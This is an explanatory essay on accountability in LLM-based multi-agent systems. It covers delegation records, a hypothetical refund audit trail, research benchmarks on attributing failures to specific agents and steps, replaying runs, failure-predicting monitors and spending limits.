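In *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario record relationships between agents in configuration files, separately from the program that runs the agents. Each relationship has a commissioner, which delegates or oversees the work, and a responsible agent, which has measurable duties.

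In the case study, an architect agent supervises a developer agent that writes part of a website. The developer agent must test at least 85% of its code. When the team needs a second developer agent, someone adds a short description of it. The system checks that an architect may supervise this type of agent and that the duties are in the right format. It then stores the relationship and writes the duties into the new agent's instructions.

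When a rule changes, anyone can search the stored relationships for the agents it affects. Adding the developer took 36 lines of configuration. Becattini and colleagues estimate that the usual approach would take over 200 lines of code, but they got this figure by multiplying the length of their short examples by about ten. The case study had only two or three agents.

The enforcement is also limited. The system can refuse a forbidden pairing, but it gives the agent its duties as instructions, and the case study doesn't test whether the agent follows them. Zhu would count only limits that the software enforces.

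The tactic adapts a pattern that the software designer Martin Fowler published in 1996 for recording responsibilities between parties in a business. In Becattini and colleagues' version, both parties to each relationship are agents rather than people. A company could bring people back in by letting a person be the commissioner.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina divides decisions into three rings according to who makes them. Humans alone set the mission and values, and guarantee agents' right to sit out a task. The system can propose changes to performance measures, governance and audits, but humans must approve them. The system sets coordination details such as thresholds and batch sizes by itself, and tests alternatives against each other. Dochkina describes this as an untried theoretical model.

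The rings protect the human role more firmly than Zhu's log does, because no agent can approve a change to the audit rules. But they reserve decisions for humans in general, without specifying which human. Some thresholds also look like coordination settings but affect the separation of duties. The shop's agents, for example, would change that separation by raising the amount above which a refund needs a second check.

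### One refund through the record

A hypothetical refund shows what a record needs in order to identify the person responsible. A shop's customer service department gives a customer a £30 credit for a faulty zip on an £80 coat. The customer later returns the coat and receives £80 instead of the £50 owed.

| Entry | Who made it | What it contains | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Grant** | Head of payment | The refund agent may pay up to £200 per order until 31 March, and may delegate | Refund policy, version 4 |
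| **2. Delegation** | Refund agent | The payment agent may pay up to £80 for this order until noon | Entry 1 |
| **3. Action** | Payment agent | Paid £80 at 10:14 after reading the claim and the original order | Entry 2 |
| **4. Objection** | Checking agent, owned by the head of internal audit | The customer had already received £30 | Entry 3 and the credit note |
| **5. Correction** | Head of payment | Accepted the objection at 15:30, wrote off the £30 and issued a new grant that requires a check for credits | Entries 1 and 4 |

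An investigator can follow the references from the payment to the delegation, and from there to the head of payment. If entry 1 named only the refund agent, the investigator would reach only a program. Entry 3 also lists what the payment agent read, which didn't include the credit note. Nobody had recognised that payment depended on customer service's credits.

The four questions about explanation, correction, record and consequences each need different fields.

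| Question | Fields needed | Among the fields Zhu lists? |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | What the agent received, the policy version, the result and the evidence | Yes |
| **Correction** | Who could stop or reverse the action, and when they learned of it | Partly, since someone can revoke a lease |
| **Record** | The grant behind each delegation, and the person who owned it at the time | Partly, since entries give the agent and its lease |
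| **Consequences** | Who judged the owner's conduct, and what followed | No |

The phrase "at the time" matters because people change jobs. A system that looks up the current head of payments could attribute an earlier failure to someone who joined last week.

Even the five entries in the example don't cover consequences. Nobody judged the head of payment, who ruled on an objection to their own department's work. The finance director could add a sixth entry after asking why nobody had thought about credits.

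The trail is simple here because one person made the grant. In the earlier example of a refund for a family emergency, the trail would lead to four department heads, and the company would still have to choose among them.

### Finding the agent that erred

A record of every handoff, which Srinivasan wants the law to require, is useful only if someone can find the mistake in it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 study, tested whether AI models could do this on 184 logs of failed tasks, mostly questions that required web research. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 came from teams of agents assembled by a program. For each log, experts marked the earliest step where fixing a mistake would have saved the task, and the agent responsible. The models then tried to identify the same step and agent.

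*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) report the two strongest sets of results from late 2026. Liao and colleagues' method starts where the failure became visible and traces back through the information that led to it. It also checks for agents stuck in a loop. A model then assesses up to four suspect steps to determine whether correcting each one would have let the task succeed.

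Guo and colleagues also check whether each agent correctly used what it received. In one log, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ended up in the final answer. Tracing the information back would lead to the program, although the program was right.

| Method | Hand-designed: agent | Hand-designed: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
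|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| **Whole log at once, from the 2025 study** | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| **Liao and colleagues** | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| **Guo and colleagues** | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |

The first two rows are from Liao and colleagues' comparison. The simple method from 2025 was much better than chance at naming the responsible agent, but on the generated teams it was worse than chance at naming the faulty step. The 2026 methods are clearly better but still miss about two thirds of the faulty steps in the hand-designed system, where their scores of 33% and 31% differ by a single log.

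Much of the improvement may come from better models rather than better methods. When Guo and colleagues ran the simple 2025 method with the same model they used for their own method, it found 24% of the faulty steps in the hand-designed system and 50% in the generated teams.

Scores can be much higher on other data. *ASCon* (2026) reports 82% for agents and 64% for steps on a different set of failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs that researchers made by replaying successful runs up to some point and then planting an error. Guo and colleagues found the planted step in 81% of the Magentic-One runs they tested, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. In 636 of those 811 runs, a field in the log revealed the planted step until they removed that field.

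A fuller record makes it easier to trace a failure to the agent and step responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 failures, along with everything each agent had received, its tool use and the system's design. Given all this and the correct answer to the task, a model identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Most of the drop in step accuracy came from leaving out what the agents had received, so a company that stores only its agents' messages and results is discarding some of its best evidence.

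### When a complete record has no single answer

Identifying the failing step is difficult partly because experts disagree about it too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. Some of the models' "wrong" answers may therefore be reasonable, and a company can't expect to settle every argument between two department heads by reading the log.

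Who gets the blame also depends on how a failing step is defined. The 2025 study marks the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues blame a later checking agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If the shop's checking agent had approved the £80 before the money went out, the head of payment would be responsible under the 2025 study's definition, and the head of internal audit under Chen and colleagues'. The shop can hold both heads responsible, each for their own part.

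Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, raise the more basic problem that a finished log alone doesn't show whether an earlier event caused a failure or only preceded it. They want investigators to restore the system to the point in question, change only the suspected cause and run it again. Neither of the 2026 methods in the table does this.

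Rerunning an agent's mistake accurately is hard because the saved files can omit details that affected the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the system's place in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored this too, every copy matched the original. A company that wants to rerun its agents' mistakes has to save such details in advance. It also needs a simulated bank so that rerunning a refund doesn't pay it again.

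### From the agent to the person

Even a perfect method for finding the faulty agent wouldn't identify the person who should answer. The payment agent in the example paid too much, but its lease allowed the payment and nobody had told it to look for credits. The head of payment should answer for the grant. The head of customer service may have to explain why the credit wasn't visible to the people who pay refunds.

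The importance of naming the right agent depends on how the company has divided ownership. Suppose four department heads own one agent each. If the investigation names the wrong agent in 26% of failures, as Liao and colleagues' method did on the hand-designed system, the company will question the wrong head first just as often. If a refunds manager owns all four agents, the company always knows whom to ask, and naming the wrong agent only delays the repair. If a single agent works for all four heads, nobody can name the wrong agent, but the company still can't tell from the agent's name which head should answer for the failure.

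This is another reason to give the whole process one owner. People can then use the record mainly to explain and repair the failure, which it is better suited to than assigning blame.

### Too long to read, too late to stop

A complete record may be too long for anyone to review. *SAFARI* reports that agents' traces have grown too long for any model to read at once, and a busy manager will read far less than a model can. The most helpful fields add to the length, because storing everything each agent received means storing much of the same text many times. Zhu also acknowledges that an uneditable log keeps growing and may expose sensitive information.

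Software can do some of the reading cheaply. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for 1,228 failed runs. On three sets of logs, it checked only 13% to 23% as many handoffs as an exhaustive search and did at least as well. An owner could read the few handoffs it selects. But the method's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs with planted errors fell from 79% when agents took four to seven steps to 56% when they took more, and real work can take far more steps. An owner who sees only a selection may also trust it too much, as participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did when an agent's process looked reasonable.

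The other objection is that the owner may learn of a mistake too late to stop it. In the example, the payment went out at 10:14 and the correction came at 15:30. Revoking a lease prevents further payments but doesn't recover money already sent.

Early warnings might help if they were reliable. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested automated monitors that predict whether a run will fail after seeing only part of it. Each monitor was scored on how often it rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%. The best monitor averaged 82% on software repairs but only 65% on customer service tasks, which are closer to refunds. At 65%, an owner would have to accept many false alarms or miss many failures. The study did not test human owners, who would also need time to read a warning and act on it.

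The owner has more control before the agent starts. Like Dayos with its IT requests, Zhu would let agents take routine, reversible actions on their own but require approval for riskier ones, even if that means waiting until a person is back at work.

The owner also has to grant the right permissions, and software helps only a little with this. Zhao and colleagues had automated checkers look for unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. Each checker's score combined the share of unnecessary permissions it found with the share of its warnings that were correct. The best checker scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for flagging every permission.

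A total limit is easier to set than a perfect list of permissions. The head of payments limited each refund to £200 but not the number of refunds, so the agent could have overpaid thousands of customers before anyone objected. With a limit of £5,000 a day, it would have had to stop after 62 refunds of £80. If each was £30 too high, the shop would have lost £1,860. The limit would also delay correct refunds on a busy day, so someone has to be available to raise it.
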